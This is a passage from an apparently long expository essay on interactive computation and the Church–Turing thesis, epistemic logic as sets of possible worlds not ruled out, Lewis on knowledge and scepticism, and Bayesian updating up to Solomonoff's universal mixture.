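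Cockshott and Michaelson then argue that interaction needs no new kind of machine. Suppose a computer learns from a teacher at a keyboard while someone records every keystroke on paper tape. An identical computer that later reads the tape will go through the same states and print the same answers. They also convert an ordinary Turing machine into a persistent one with a small change to its program. Wherever the original machine would halt after an output, the new one returns to its start state and reads more input, keeping the contents of its work tape.

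The recording shows that every answer followed from the keystrokes by ordinary computation. It doesn't show that anyone could have prepared the tape in advance, because the teacher's next question may depend on the last answer. The same disagreement applies to the altered program. Cockshott and Michaelson regard the result as a classic Turing machine that never terminates, while Goldin and Wegner could reply that a classic Turing machine has all its input on the tape at the start. Both sides would accept the same program but differ over whether the way the input arrives is part of the machine.

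Cockshott and Michaelson concede to Wegner that a computer with input can produce more information than one without. If a computer starts with an empty disk and a start-up chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits (64 kilobytes), and receives no input, then everything it writes contains hardly more information than the chip does. The information in a text here means the length of the shortest program that generates it. The limit no longer applies if someone connects a keyboard.

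By 2005, the defenders of interaction no longer contested the original thesis. In *The Role of Agent Interaction in Models of Computing* (2005), a collection of short reviews by panel members including Wegner and Farhad Arbab, Goldin writes that the Church–Turing thesis "remains true" but concerns only the computation of functions. In her view, the myth is that it also means a Turing machine can do anything a computer can do. She blames textbooks for defining "algorithm" inconsistently. Some restricted the word to procedures that compute functions, while others gave making potato vodka and filling a ditch with sand as examples. Computer scientists came to believe both that algorithms cover everything computers do and that they are equivalent to Turing machines. In *The Interactive Nature of Computing* (2008), Goldin and Wegner therefore aim their refutation at this "strong" version of the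 thesis, which they say Turing never intended.

Goldin agrees with Prasse and Rittgen about the computation of functions. The strong thesis is easy to refute if "anything" includes taking part in an exchange, but it is unclear how much that refutation shows. Aaronson parodies it with a Turing machine attached to a toaster, which can make toast when an ordinary Turing machine cannot. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a theory of computation would naturally cover exchanges of symbols but not making toast. Goldin also has a good example in operating systems, which never deliver a final output. A theory that considers only final outputs cannot distinguish an operating system from a program that loops forever and does nothing.

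Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022), in *Modelling interactive computing systems*, find both sides of the debate unhelpful for understanding actual computers. They argue that whether a model of interaction reduces to a Turing machine is a different question from which mechanisms let a computer respond to outside events. The dispute has nonetheless continued since the original exchanges. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, still hold that the computations of the mind fall outside the scope of the Church–Turing thesis.

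### Uncountably many streams

In a message sent a day after the one on expressiveness, Wegner (1999) gave another argument, which he considered a proof. He noted that there are as many finite strings as integers, but as many infinite streams as real numbers. He concluded that coinduction extends definition and reasoning to domains whose elements cannot all be listed, and that interaction machines belong to these larger domains.

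The count is correct, but the difference in size comes entirely from the inputs, because Wegner compares Turing machines that receive finite strings with interaction machines that receive infinite streams. The machine that copies its input is about as simple as a machine can be, yet it has uncountably many runs, one for every infinite input stream. A Turing machine that reads an endless tape from left to right and copies it has just as many.

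Every persistent Turing machine has a finite program, so there are only countably many such programs. But there are uncountably many functions from finite lists of inputs to outputs, so most of these behaviours do not belong to any persistent Turing machine. At any moment, a machine has received only a finite list of inputs, and it has taken only steps that a Turing machine could take. If it is deterministic and completes every step, an ordinary Turing machine can compute its latest output from that list.

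If a Turing machine can simulate the environment as well as the agent, a single Turing machine can run both together, pass each one's outputs to the other, and print their whole exchange without receiving any input. Anything uncomputable in a deterministic exchange must therefore come from an environment that no Turing machine can simulate. In 2002, Goldin and Wegner themselves described the streams as created "in partnership with an (uncomputable) environment". If such an environment sent the items of the halting stream one by one, the copying machine would print them all, but it would be odd to credit the machine with solving the halting problem.

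Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann add the uncomputable element explicitly by giving their interactive Turing machines *advice*, outside information that may be uncomputable. *On the Executability of Interactive Computation* (2016) compares their model with *reactive* Turing machines, which can communicate with their surroundings during a computation. Advice lets reactive machines execute every countable transition system, including the many uncomputable ones, though the machines may sometimes get caught in endless internal activity.

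In *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines* (2012), Wegner, Eberbach and Mark Burgin make the stronger claim that interaction machines with multiple simple components can accept arbitrary languages, where a language is any set of finite strings. A cardinality argument supports the critics here, because there are uncountably many languages but only countably many finite collections of components that have finite descriptions. To accept every language, the machines need something that has no finite description, such as infinitely many components.

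Ammon offers a different proof of Wegner's thesis. Suppose a Turing machine produces a list f₁, f₂, … of computable functions on the natural numbers. The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 is also computable, and it differs from each fₙ at n, so the list is incomplete. A system that interacts with such a machine can thus always construct a function that is not on the machine's list. The proof is sound, but an ordinary Turing machine can also construct g by running a short program that takes the first machine's list as input. Ammon does not regard his result as a refutation of Church's or Turing's thesis.

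Wegner also applies his cardinality argument to the physical world, which he takes to be at least as large as the set of environments in his model. A correspondent had objected that no instrument gives a reading with infinite precision, so the size of the world is inferred rather than observed. Wegner replied that the question was mathematical, not philosophical. But mathematics can only establish how many environments the model contains, and it is a separate assumption that the world contains them all.

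### What changes with the observer

Observation equivalence is still useful for questions that the theory of computable functions doesn't address. Suppose an engineer wants to replace M₃ with M₄ in a device that resets the machine after every two inputs. Nobody will notice the change, because both machines always print 0, 0. If the device resets the machine only after every three inputs, the replacement is a fault. To decide whether the replacement is acceptable, the engineer has to know who will use the machine and how.

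*Reactive Turing Machines* (2011) similarly assesses what its machines can express relative to a chosen equivalence, a variant of bisimilarity that also accounts for endless internal activity. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) applies this approach to predictive processing, the theory that agents act and learn to reduce errors in predicting their observations. It compares three standard notions of equivalence to find the one closest to what the theory's proponents claim. Under these notions, two processes can be equivalent because they yield the same observations over time, even if their structures differ.

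What an observer can conclude also depends on what the observer already knows. Wegner notes that finite testing can show that two SIMs differ but never that they are equivalent. This limit does not apply if the observer knows that both are deterministic and have at most m and n internal states. Two such machines that agree on every sequence of m + n − 1 inputs will agree on all longer sequences, because longer tests sort the m + n states into smaller and smaller groups. If an increase in length splits no group, no later increase will, and m + n states cannot form more than m + n groups. M₂ and M₃ have two and three states, so four inputs are certain to be enough, though in fact two are.

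But M₃ follows the same rule whether or not anyone sends it a third input. Its function from lists of inputs to outputs is the same for every observer, although different observers see different parts of it. Wegner's comparison with people supports this reading, since someone who never gets a demanding task may still be intelligent.

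## Knowledge as the set of worlds not ruled out

An observer who knows that a machine is either M₃ or M₄ can rule out one of them as soon as they see an output that it would not produce. An agent in an incompletely known environment is in a similar position but usually has many more candidates, and its own actions affect what it sees next. The epistemic claim is that the agent should keep every candidate its observations have not ruled out. A theory of knowledge based on this idea dates from 1962, long before Wegner and Goldin's proposal.

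### Finding a place in a corridor

Suppose a robot has a map of a corridor with five cells in a row: door, wall, door, door, wall. Its sensor shows whether there is a door or a wall beside it. The robot moves one cell right at each step, and stays put if it is already in cell 5. It doesn't know which cell it starts in.

To keep track of where it could be, the robot does two things after each step. It first moves every remaining cell forward, replacing it with the cell to which the step leads. It then deletes every cell whose reading disagrees with the sensor. If the sensor shows door, wall, door, the sets are:

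| Reading | Possible cells before the reading | Possible cells after it |
|---|---|---|
| door | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {1, 3, 4} |
| wall | {2, 4, 5} | {2, 5} |
| door | {3, 5} | {3} |

In general, if K is the set before an action a, and the agent then observes o, the new set is

K′ = {t : t shows o, and a can lead from some s in K to t}.

The word "can" allows for actions with several possible results. Huang and van der Meyden (2016) describe environments in this general form in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis*. In one of their examples, two robots with unreliable motors are on a track, and a robot that tries to move may stay where it is. With such a motor, the corridor robot's set of possible cells would grow from {3} to {3, 4} at its next step. Both cells have a door, so the next reading would not rule out either one.

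Observations only rule worlds out, but the sets in the table can grow because they contain positions rather than worlds. If the map is correct and the motor reliable, the starting cell determines everything that will happen, so there is one world for each starting cell. The remaining starting cells are {1, 3, 4}, then {1, 4}, then {1}. With an unreliable motor, a world must also specify whether the motor would work at each step. The set of possible worlds still never grows. The robot can also become certain of its position without knowing which world it is in. If it covers its sensor and takes four steps right, it must be in cell 5, but all five starting cells are still possible.

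Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, make a similar distinction between sentences. "At time 0 the block is on the table" keeps its truth value, while the truth value of "The block is on the table" may change when someone moves the block. They find that this distinction accounts for a large part of the difference between two standard theories of belief change, one usually said to be about static worlds and the other about changing ones.

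### Two senses of "largest"

After the first two readings, the set {2} fits the record just as well as {2, 5}. The robot keeps {2, 5} because it is the largest set that fits, and choosing a smaller one would mean guessing. Goldin and Wegner's preference for greatest fixed points seems to follow the same principle.

The surviving set can be described as a greatest fixed point. Let E be the set of worlds that agree with every reading so far, which is the intersection of the sets of worlds that agree with each reading. The rule F(X) = X ∩ E keeps the members of X that agree with every reading. Its greatest fixed point is E and its least is the empty set, but every other subset of E is also a fixed point, because the rule never makes one world's membership depend on another's. The X on the right-hand side is unnecessary. Without it, the rule becomes F(X) = E, whose only fixed point is E, so the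 least and greatest fixed points are the same and calling E a "greatest fixed point" adds nothing to defining it as an intersection.

Each set in the calculation for positions depends on another, but the calculation has a starting point, which can even be the last reading. That reading was a door, which fits cells 1, 3 and 4. Only cell 2 shows a wall and leads to one of these, and only cell 1 shows a door and leads to cell 2, so the robot started in cell 1. The last reading is the base case, and the other sets follow by ordinary induction.

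If the record never ends, there is no last reading to work back from. Call a position good at time n if it shows the nth reading and the nth action can lead from it to a position that is good at time n + 1. This condition holds trivially if no position is ever good, so the least fixed point is empty and would rule out every position whatever the readings were. The greatest fixed point contains exactly the positions from which the agent could go on matching the record forever. The choice between the two fixed points matters here because a position leaves its future open. A complete world specifies every response, so the worlds not ruled out by an infinite record are just the intersection of infinitely many sets of worlds, with no fixed point to choose.

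No agent ever has an infinite record, but it may have general information about the future. In the earlier four-state system, only a and b can keep moving forever. If the states all look alike and the agent knows that the system will never stop, it can rule out c and d before observing anything, and its surviving set is the greatest fixed point {a, b}. Deleting dead ends until none are left gives the same set, although with infinite branching this can take infinitely many rounds.

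Many models exclude dead ends from the start. Huang and van der Meyden assume that every state has at least one successor under every combination of the agents' actions. The set of all states then supports itself, so every state that fits the past can continue forever. An agent could still need the greatest fixed point if it knew something more specific, such as that an alarm will never go off.

### Hintikka's definition and the partition model

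Jaakko Hintikka based a logic of knowledge on the worlds an agent has not ruled out in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world compatible with the agent's information. After its second reading, the corridor robot knows that it is not in cell 3, because in the remaining worlds it is in cell 2 or cell 5. It does not know whether its next step will bring it to a door.

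A common version of the theory starts with pairs of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. No agent can tell a world from itself. If it cannot tell w from v, it cannot tell v from w. If it can tell neither w from v nor v from u, the theory assumes that it cannot tell w from u. These three conditions divide the worlds into separate groups, such as {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5} for the robot's first reading. The agent knows whatever is true in every world of the group that contains the actual world. Economists have used an equivalent model since Robert Aumann's 1976 work.

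Write Kp for "the agent knows p". The statements about knowledge that hold in all such models form a logic called S5, and its main principles are

- K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq): the agent knows what follows from things it knows,
- Kp → p: what the agent knows is true,
- Kp → KKp: if the agent knows something, it knows that it does,
- ¬Kp → K¬Kp: if the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not.

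The second principle holds because the actual world belongs to its own group. The last two hold because the agent knows the same things in every world of a group.

Hintikka himself rejected the last principle. For him, the alternatives to a situation are those in which the agent knows at least as much as it does in that situation. If the robot knows only that it is at a door, one alternative is a situation in which it has worked out that it is in cell 3. The reverse does not hold, so the worlds no longer fall into groups. Timothy Williamson has objected to the third principle in cases where observation is slightly inexact.

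Voorbraak proved in 1993 that, under the fourth principle, an agent can never wrongly believe that it knows something if its beliefs are consistent and it believes everything it knows. If it did not know p, it would know that it did not, and so believe that it did not, which would contradict its belief that it knew p. This result is strange because a robot with a map of the wrong building may well be sure that it knows where it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the principle as a closed-world assumption, under which the agent has a complete overview of the possible worlds and of its own information. The corridor robot's programmer makes this assumption when choosing the five cells.

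According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, Hintikka in 2007 still divided possible scenarios into those compatible with what he knew and those incompatible with it. This division connects knowledge with sets of worlds, but it does not explain how evidence rules a world out.

Friedman and Halpern define knowledge using the agent's *local state*, which contains whatever information the agent has stored. The environment has its own state, and a *run* specifies both states at every moment. An agent knows a statement at some moment of a run if the statement is true at every moment of every run where the agent has the same local state. Grouping the moments of all runs by the agent's local state puts each moment in exactly one group, so all the principles of S5 hold.

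How much an agent knows therefore depends on its memory. Huang and van der Meyden use a version in which only the current observation counts. The corridor robot then knows no more after its third reading than after its first, because "door" always leaves cells 1, 3 and 4 possible. Even this modest knowledge can guide behaviour. One of the robots on the track starts at position 0 and has to keep moving until it knows it has reached position 2 or beyond. If its sensor may be wrong by at most one position, a reading of 2 could come from position 1, but a reading of 3 cannot come from anywhere below 2, so the robot should stop when it reads 3.

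### A circuit that passes its tests

Friedman and Halpern apply their definition to an agent that looks for faults in an electronic circuit. The agent sets the input lines, reads the output lines and remembers every result. The faults do not change over time. After some tests, the agent knows only that the set of faulty components is consistent with all the results. Even if every output has been correct, the agent does not know that the circuit is sound, because there might be a fault that shows only on inputs it has not tried.

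For example, an AND gate should output 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate that is stuck at 0 gives the correct output for the inputs 00, 01 and 10, so an agent that has tried only these three cannot rule out that its gate is stuck. It can rule this out if it tries 11 and the gate outputs 1.

The number of tests needed depends on which faults are possible. If every faulty gate is stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, correct outputs for the inputs 11 and 00 prove that a gate is sound. If a faulty gate can give any output at any time, it might give the correct one in every test, so no series of tests can prove a gate sound. Similarly, an observer can prove two machines equivalent only if it knows a bound on the number of their internal states. Both proofs rely on the agent having excluded some worlds before the first test.

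An engineer whose circuit has passed a thousand tests would still believe that it works. Friedman and Halpern define belief separately from knowledge, as truth in the most plausible situations the agent considers possible. Their measure of plausibility may be much rougher than probability, and they require only that a set of worlds be at least as plausible as any of its subsets. Suppose a circuit with fewer faults is always more plausible than one with more. The agent then believes that the circuit is sound until an output is wrong, and afterwards believes that it has the smallest number of faults that explains the results. The agent has retracted a belief, as Goldin and Wegner said agents must be able to do, but has lost no knowledge, because it never knew that the circuit was sound.

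### Only knowing

The surviving set also determines what an agent does not know, and the operator K expresses this badly. It is true that the robot knows it is in cell 2 or cell 5 after its second reading, but it would also be true of a robot that knew it was in cell 2. Hector Levesque introduced a logic in which one can say that a certain statement is *all* the agent knows. Halpern and Lakemeyer (2018), in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, first explain how it works for a single agent. Let W be the set of worlds that the agent considers possible. The agent

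- knows at least p if p is true in every world in W,
- knows at most p if p is false in every world outside W,
- knows only p if both conditions hold, so that W contains exactly the worlds where p is true.

With two basic statements, p and q, there are four worlds. The agent knows at least p if its set of worlds is any of these three nonempty sets: the world where p and q are both true, the world where p is true and q is false, or both worlds together. It knows only p if its set is the last of these. An agent that knows only p therefore does not know q, while one that knows at least p may know q. Levesque wanted to capture inferences such as the one from "All I know is that Tweety is a bird and that birds typically fly" to the conclusion that Tweety flies. Someone who then learns that Tweety is a penguin has to give up the conclusion, because the premise about all they know is no longer true.

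Only knowing expresses in logic the instruction to keep the largest set. If p is a statement about the environment, p alone decides which worlds belong to W, and no fixed point is involved. A fixed point is involved if the statement is about the agent's own knowledge. Suppose all a robot knows is "If I know that there is a door ahead, then there is one". Two sets satisfy the definition. One contains all worlds, so the robot doesn't know whether there is a door, and the statement is trivially true in every world. The other contains only the worlds with a door, so the robot knows there is one, and the statement is false in all other worlds. These are the greatest and the least fixed points of the same monotone rule. The greatest is clearly more sensible, because in the smaller set the robot's knowledge of the door rests only on itself. So the choice between fixed points can matter even when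 there are finitely many worlds and no unending future.

If we change the statement to "If I do not know that there is a door ahead, then there is one", no set satisfies the definition. A robot that considers all worlds possible would have to exclude those without a door, but after excluding them it would have to consider them possible again. The rule is not monotone, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem does not apply.

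Levesque also calls certain sets of worlds "maximal", in yet another sense of the word. Suppose that for each day of an endless future, a basic statement says that a lamp is on that day, and that W contains every world except the one where the lamp is on every day. Any single sentence mentions only finitely many days, so every sentence that is true throughout W is also true in the missing world. Adding this world therefore doesn't change any of the agent's beliefs about the lamp. A maximal set already contains every world that can be added without changing the agent's beliefs. Sentences have the same limit here as finite experiments had for systems with infinitely many branches. The maximal set obtained from W is the largest set that gives the agent the same beliefs, but it is the *smallest* fixed point containing W of the operation that adds such worlds. The greatest fixed point of that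 operation is always the set of all worlds, which would describe an agent that knows nothing about its environment.

### Lewis on ignoring possibilities

How well these definitions work depends on the initial set of worlds. The corridor robot ended up with {3} because its set never included a world with a broken sensor or a wrong map. If it had, some such world would have fitted the readings door, wall, door, and whatever the robot read next, another would have fitted that too, so the robot would never have known where it was.

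Philosophers call this kind of argument sceptical, and Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, takes it seriously. He says that a person knows a statement if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false. A possibility survives if the person has exactly the same perceptual experience and memory in it as they actually have. This resembles Friedman and Halpern's test of having the same local state. Having the evidence eliminates possibilities, whether or not the evidence is accurate. For example, a sensor that wrongly shows a door still eliminates the worlds in which it shows a wall. Schwarz, in *Lewis on knowing one's evidence*, points out that on this account everyone trivially knows what experiences they have, and contrasts this with Lewis's claim elsewhere that experiences are brain states.

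On this test, no one can ever eliminate the possibility of a demon who gives them exactly the experiences they actually have. Lewis does not want to conclude that people know almost nothing, but he also finds it odd to say that someone knows something without having eliminated every possibility of error. So he adds a proviso to the definition: "Psst! – except for those possibilities that we are properly ignoring".

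Most of the paper is about the word "properly". Lewis says that people may never ignore what is actually the case. They also may not ignore a possibility that they believe, or ought to believe, to a sufficient degree, and that degree is lower when more is at stake. Jurors should consider fairly unlikely ways in which the accused could be innocent, but they can normally ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the shot. People also may not ignore a possibility that strikingly resembles one they have to consider for another reason. This explains why nobody knows that their lottery ticket will lose, however many tickets there are, and so why a high probability isn't enough for knowledge. One ticket will in fact win, so nobody may ignore that possibility, and every other ticket's winning is just like it.

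Unless they have reason not to, people may assume that perception, memory and testimony are reliable, that samples are representative, and that the best explanation of their evidence is true. They may also ignore what everyone around them ignores.

By this standard, the corridor robot can know where it is without checking its sensor, provided the sensor and the map are correct, though it may not be able to tell whether they are. If it reads wall, door, wall, the surviving sets are, in turn, {2, 5}, {3} and the empty set, so it has evidence that one of its assumptions is false. But in the wrong building it could read door, wall, door and end up with {3}, with no evidence that its map is wrong.

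Lewis's last rule is the most controversial. It says that a possibility people are paying attention to is not being ignored, and so is not being properly ignored. As soon as someone mentions the demon, it is no longer true in that conversation that anyone knows they have hands. Once people forget about the demon, their ordinary claims to knowledge are true again. The truth of these claims depends on which possibilities the speakers and hearers ignore, even if the person they are talking about ignores different ones. Piazza and Dolcini (2020), in *Possibilities Regained*, treat this loss of knowledge under reflection as the bad news about Lewis's solution.

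The rule allows Lewis to keep the principle that people know what follows from things they know. Fred Dretske had argued against this principle on the grounds that someone can know that they have hands, which implies that they are not a handless victim of a deceiving demon, but it seems that nobody can know that they are not such a victim. Lewis replies that the principle holds within either context, but the context changes halfway through the argument. The claim to know that one has hands is true while everyone is ignoring the demon, but the claim to know that one is not the demon's victim is false because it mentions the demon.

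Lewis holds that attending to sceptical possibilities makes knowledge disappear, so he has to explain how two epistemologists can discuss demons on a walk and still know the way home. He suggests that minds have compartments, and that the one used for navigation keeps its knowledge while the one used for philosophy loses it. *Compartmentalized Knowledge* objects that people would then know things while attending to sceptical possibilities, which contradicts the claim Lewis's strategy depends on.

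Lewis's explanation of why people have such an odd concept is more convincing than the compartments. He guesses that it is a messy short cut for people who cannot meet perfect Bayesian standards. Nobody can keep an exact record of which possibilities they have eliminated, but ignoring most possibilities makes the task easier. He partly agrees that science can do without the word "know". In his view, science is about eliminating possibilities and the changes in belief that result. On this account, the surviving set is the precise idea, and everyday talk about knowledge describes it only roughly.

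### Consequences and concepts that an agent misses

An agent with a surviving set knows everything that is true throughout the set, including what it has not worked out. It therefore knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, call this *logical omniscience* and credit Hintikka with noticing and naming it in 1962. They consider it inappropriate for agents who have limited resources or lack some of the relevant concepts. A novice investor, for example, may never have heard of the price-earnings ratio, even though it is relevant to deciding whether to buy a stock.

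Lewis accepts an extreme form of omniscience. On his view, if every even number above 2 is necessarily the sum of two primes, then everyone knows this, although they may not recognize it in these words. He sets the problem aside as one about how people recognize propositions, but it is hard to ignore for a finite agent. In the circuit example, the test results may be compatible with only one set of faulty components, yet finding that set may take longer than replacing the circuit.

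Ronald Fagin and Halpern replied by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. An agent *implicitly* knows whatever is true in every world it has not ruled out. It *explicitly* knows a statement if it implicitly knows the statement and is also aware of it. Awareness can mean, for example, that the agent has all the concepts in the statement, or that it can compute the statement's truth value within a given time.

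The two meanings of awareness solve different problems. If awareness means having the concepts, an agent that understands p and q still explicitly knows every logical truth about them, however complicated. A time limit on reasoning does restrict this knowledge, but then the set of worlds not ruled out explains little of what the agent explicitly knows, and most of the interesting questions are about what the agent can compute.

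Hintikka made two other replies, and Max Cresswell made one. Jago (2006) argues in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that both of Hintikka's fail. Cresswell's can be amended, but according to Jago it then becomes a theory of knowledge as a relation to sentences, a view that defenders of possible worlds often criticize. This suggests that the set of worlds not ruled out describes what an agent's evidence supports better than what the agent has inferred from it.

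The partition model also cannot represent an agent who lacks a concept, such as the novice investor. Under one common definition of awareness, which Halpern and Rêgo trace to economists, an agent is aware of p if it knows p or knows that it does not know p. The fourth principle of S5 guarantees that one of these always holds, so every agent in the model is aware of everything.

Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini, and later Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper, solved this by giving worlds vocabularies of different sizes. The worlds the investor considers possible do not contain the price-earnings ratio, so statements about it are neither true nor false there. Halpern and Rêgo show that the later model is close to the standard one, since adding the assumption that every statement is true or false yields ordinary S5. They also show that the model corresponds to a version of Fagin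 and Halpern's awareness under a weaker notion of validity, which requires only that a statement never be false.

Hintikka built a similar limit into his definition. In 1969, he explained that by "all possible worlds" he meant those we can distinguish in the part of our language we are using. So when an agent keeps the largest set of worlds that fits its observations, that set can include only worlds someone has already described. Likewise, the greatest fixed point kept the object ∞ only if ∞ was in the original set.

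The update also cannot extend the set, because it only moves worlds forward and deletes those that disagree with an observation. If the corridor robot learns that workers sometimes brick up doors, it has to split each of its worlds into several, depending on which doors were bricked up and when. Some worlds that the robot never represented may fit all its past readings, and it now has to add them.

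## Putting probabilities on the remaining worlds

A surviving set specifies which worlds are still possible, but not how likely each one is. After its second reading, for example, the corridor robot knows only that it is in cell 2 or cell 5. A Bayesian agent also gives each world a probability. Its probabilities before an observation are its *prior*, and the updated probabilities are its *posterior*.

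### What the posterior keeps

Suppose there are finitely many worlds, and the prior P gives each of them a positive probability. Let E be the set of worlds that agree with the observations so far. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a world w is

P(w | E) = P(E | w) · P(w) / P(E).

If the observations are exact, a world either agrees with them or does not, so P(E | w) is 1 for worlds in E and 0 for all others. Each world in E then has posterior probability P(w)/P(E), and every other world has probability 0. The worlds with positive posterior probability, called the *support* of the posterior, are therefore exactly the surviving set. This derivation needs only a positive prior and a division, and uses neither induction nor coinduction.

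Updating deletes some worlds and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If one surviving world was three times as probable as another before the update, it still is afterwards. In the driving example, a uniform prior gives each of the 128 worlds a probability of 1/128, and after three pictures the 16 remaining worlds have a probability of 1/16 each. The posterior therefore depends only on the prior and on which worlds survive.

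If the observations rule out every world, P(E) is 0 and the formula has no value. This happens to the corridor robot when an exact sensor reads wall, door, wall. Both accounts work properly only if the true environment is among those the agent can represent, an assumption that Bayesians call *realizability*. (The word has a different sense in the title of Vardhan's paper, which is about what finite machines can produce.)

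Probabilities for a few statements do not determine the probabilities of worlds. In *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic*, Logan (2026) imagines Anne checking two programs. She is 60 per cent certain that the first always makes B true if A is true when it starts, and 60 per cent certain that the second always makes D true if C is true when it starts. A third program acts like the first when A is true and like the second when C is true. Logan argues that, without further information, Anne should be no more than 20 per cent certain that the third program makes B or D true. The 40 per cent of worlds where the first program fails might not overlap with the 40 per cent where the second fails, which would leave only 20 per cent where both work. Anne's two judgements are also compatible with both programs failing in the same worlds, in which case both would work in 60 per cent of them.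 Logan therefore assigns probabilities to complete ways the programs could behave. The programs have one definite behaviour, and the probabilities express only Anne's ignorance of it.

### A sensor that errs

Now suppose each of the corridor robot's sensor readings has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The cells still show door, wall, door, door, wall. The robot moves as before and starts with a uniform prior over the five cells. If it reads door, wall, door, its probabilities after each reading are as follows.

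| Reading | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| wall | 0 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| door | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The last row comes from working through each starting cell. If the robot starts in cell 1, it ends in cell 3 and all three readings are correct, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. If it starts in cell 2, it ends in cell 4 and the first two readings are wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The other three starts all end in cell 5, with probabilities 0.009, 0.081 and 0.009. Adding the probabilities for each final cell and dividing by the total, 0.837, gives 0.87 for cell 3, 0.01 for cell 4 and 0.12 for cell 5.

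No reading rules out a cell, because any reading could be an error. The set of possible cells shrinks to {3, 4, 5} only because the robot has taken two steps to the right, so a robot that tracked only this set would gain nothing from its readings. An exact sensor would have left only cell 3. A robot that tracks probabilities does gain from the unreliable sensor. Just before the third reading, cell 5 was more probable than cell 3, at 0.55 against 0.45, but after it cell 3 is about seven times as probable as cell 5.

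This is consistent with the result about the support, because a complete world must also specify when the sensor errs. Each of the five starting cells has 2³ = 8 possible patterns of errors, which gives 40 worlds. For each cell, exactly one pattern produces the readings door, wall, door, so the readings rule out 35 worlds and leave five. The prior already made worlds with fewer errors more probable, and the readings did not change the ratios between the probabilities of the five that remain.

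Probabilities also explain why an engineer trusts a circuit after many tests, even if those tests can never rule out a fault. Suppose that 1 per cent of gates are faulty and that a faulty gate gives the correct output half the time, at random. After a gate gives ten correct outputs, the probability that it is faulty has fallen to about 1 in 100,000.

A drawback of the noisy model is that the readings wall, door, wall no longer reveal that an assumption is false. Afterwards, the robot assigns a probability of 0.68 to cell 5, 0.32 to cell 4, and almost nothing to cell 3. If the map is correct, the robot had about a 5 per cent chance of getting these readings, which is low but not alarming. It can conclude that it is in the wrong building only if it gave some probability to other maps at the start.

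### Possible worlds with probability zero

The support result can fail if there are infinitely many worlds. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, and each world is an infinite sequence of heads and tails. Any particular sequence has probability ½ of matching the first toss, ¼ of matching the first two, and 1/2ⁿ of matching the first n. These probabilities approach 0 as n grows, so the probability of the whole sequence is 0. This is true of every sequence, even though one of them will occur. Before the first toss, the surviving set therefore contains every world, but the set of worlds with positive probability is empty.

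Some philosophers think that a rational prior should give every possible world a positive probability. For the coin, they propose *infinitesimals*, which are positive but smaller than 1/n for every natural number n. Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not help. Let x be the probability that the coin lands heads on every toss, and let y be the probability that it lands heads on every toss from the second onwards. Landing heads on every toss also requires heads on the first, so x = y/2. Now suppose someone starts tossing another fair coin at the time of the first coin's second toss, and the two coins are tossed together from then on. The new coin's probability of always landing heads should be y, because its tosses run in parallel with the rest of the first coin's. It should also be x, because the starting time should make no difference. So x = y, and since x = y/2, x =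 0.

Ruth Weintraub replied in 2008, and others have since defended infinitesimals too. A common reply is that x and y need not be equal, because the complete series of tosses contains every toss from the second onwards, plus the first. Williamson's opponents must then accept that two coins can have different probabilities of landing heads forever, even if the coins differ only in when the tossing started. This is a drawback, but so is giving probability 0 to something that might happen.

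An agent that sees only finitely many tosses can avoid the dispute by defining the support as the set of sequences whose finite beginnings all have positive probability. Before the first toss, the support contains all sequences. After n tosses, it is again the surviving set, which contains exactly the sequences that begin with the observed results. Greatest fixed points are not necessary here either, because consistent probabilities for the finite beginnings determine the probabilities of all the usual sets of infinite sequences.

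The two accounts still differ when an agent knows something it could not learn from any finite observation. Suppose the agent knows that a lamp will be off on at least one day of an endless future. This removes one sequence from its surviving set, the one in which the lamp is always on. But if the agent treats each day as a toss of a fair coin, that sequence already had probability 0, so removing it changes no probabilities. The agent's posterior is the same as it would be without this knowledge, a limit similar to one in Levesque's logic.

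The agent can avoid these difficulties if the worlds can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on. It can then give them probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which are all positive and add up to 1. It has to favour some worlds over others, because infinitely many equal positive numbers do not have a finite sum.

### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed favouring worlds that a short computer program can generate. Every program is a finite text, so one can list all programs, and each computable environment can have a positive prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a version for agents that act. Let ν stand for an environment that gives a probability to each series of observations for each series of actions. The agent's overall prediction is the weighted average, or *mixture*,

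ξ(observations | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(observations | actions),

where the sum includes every environment in the class. A standard choice of weights is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)). Here K(ν) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. The programs must be such that none is the beginning of another. The number 2^(−length) is then the chance of producing a given program by tossing a coin for each bit, so the weights add up to at most 1.

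The environments in the mixture may respond at random, so each corresponds to a probability distribution over worlds. As in the driving example, an observation cannot depend on actions the agent has yet to take. An environment may stop producing observations, which one can interpret as the end of the environment or the death of the agent. The mixture includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, without ever showing how close the approximation is. The same is true of the mixture itself, so no real agent can calculate it exactly.

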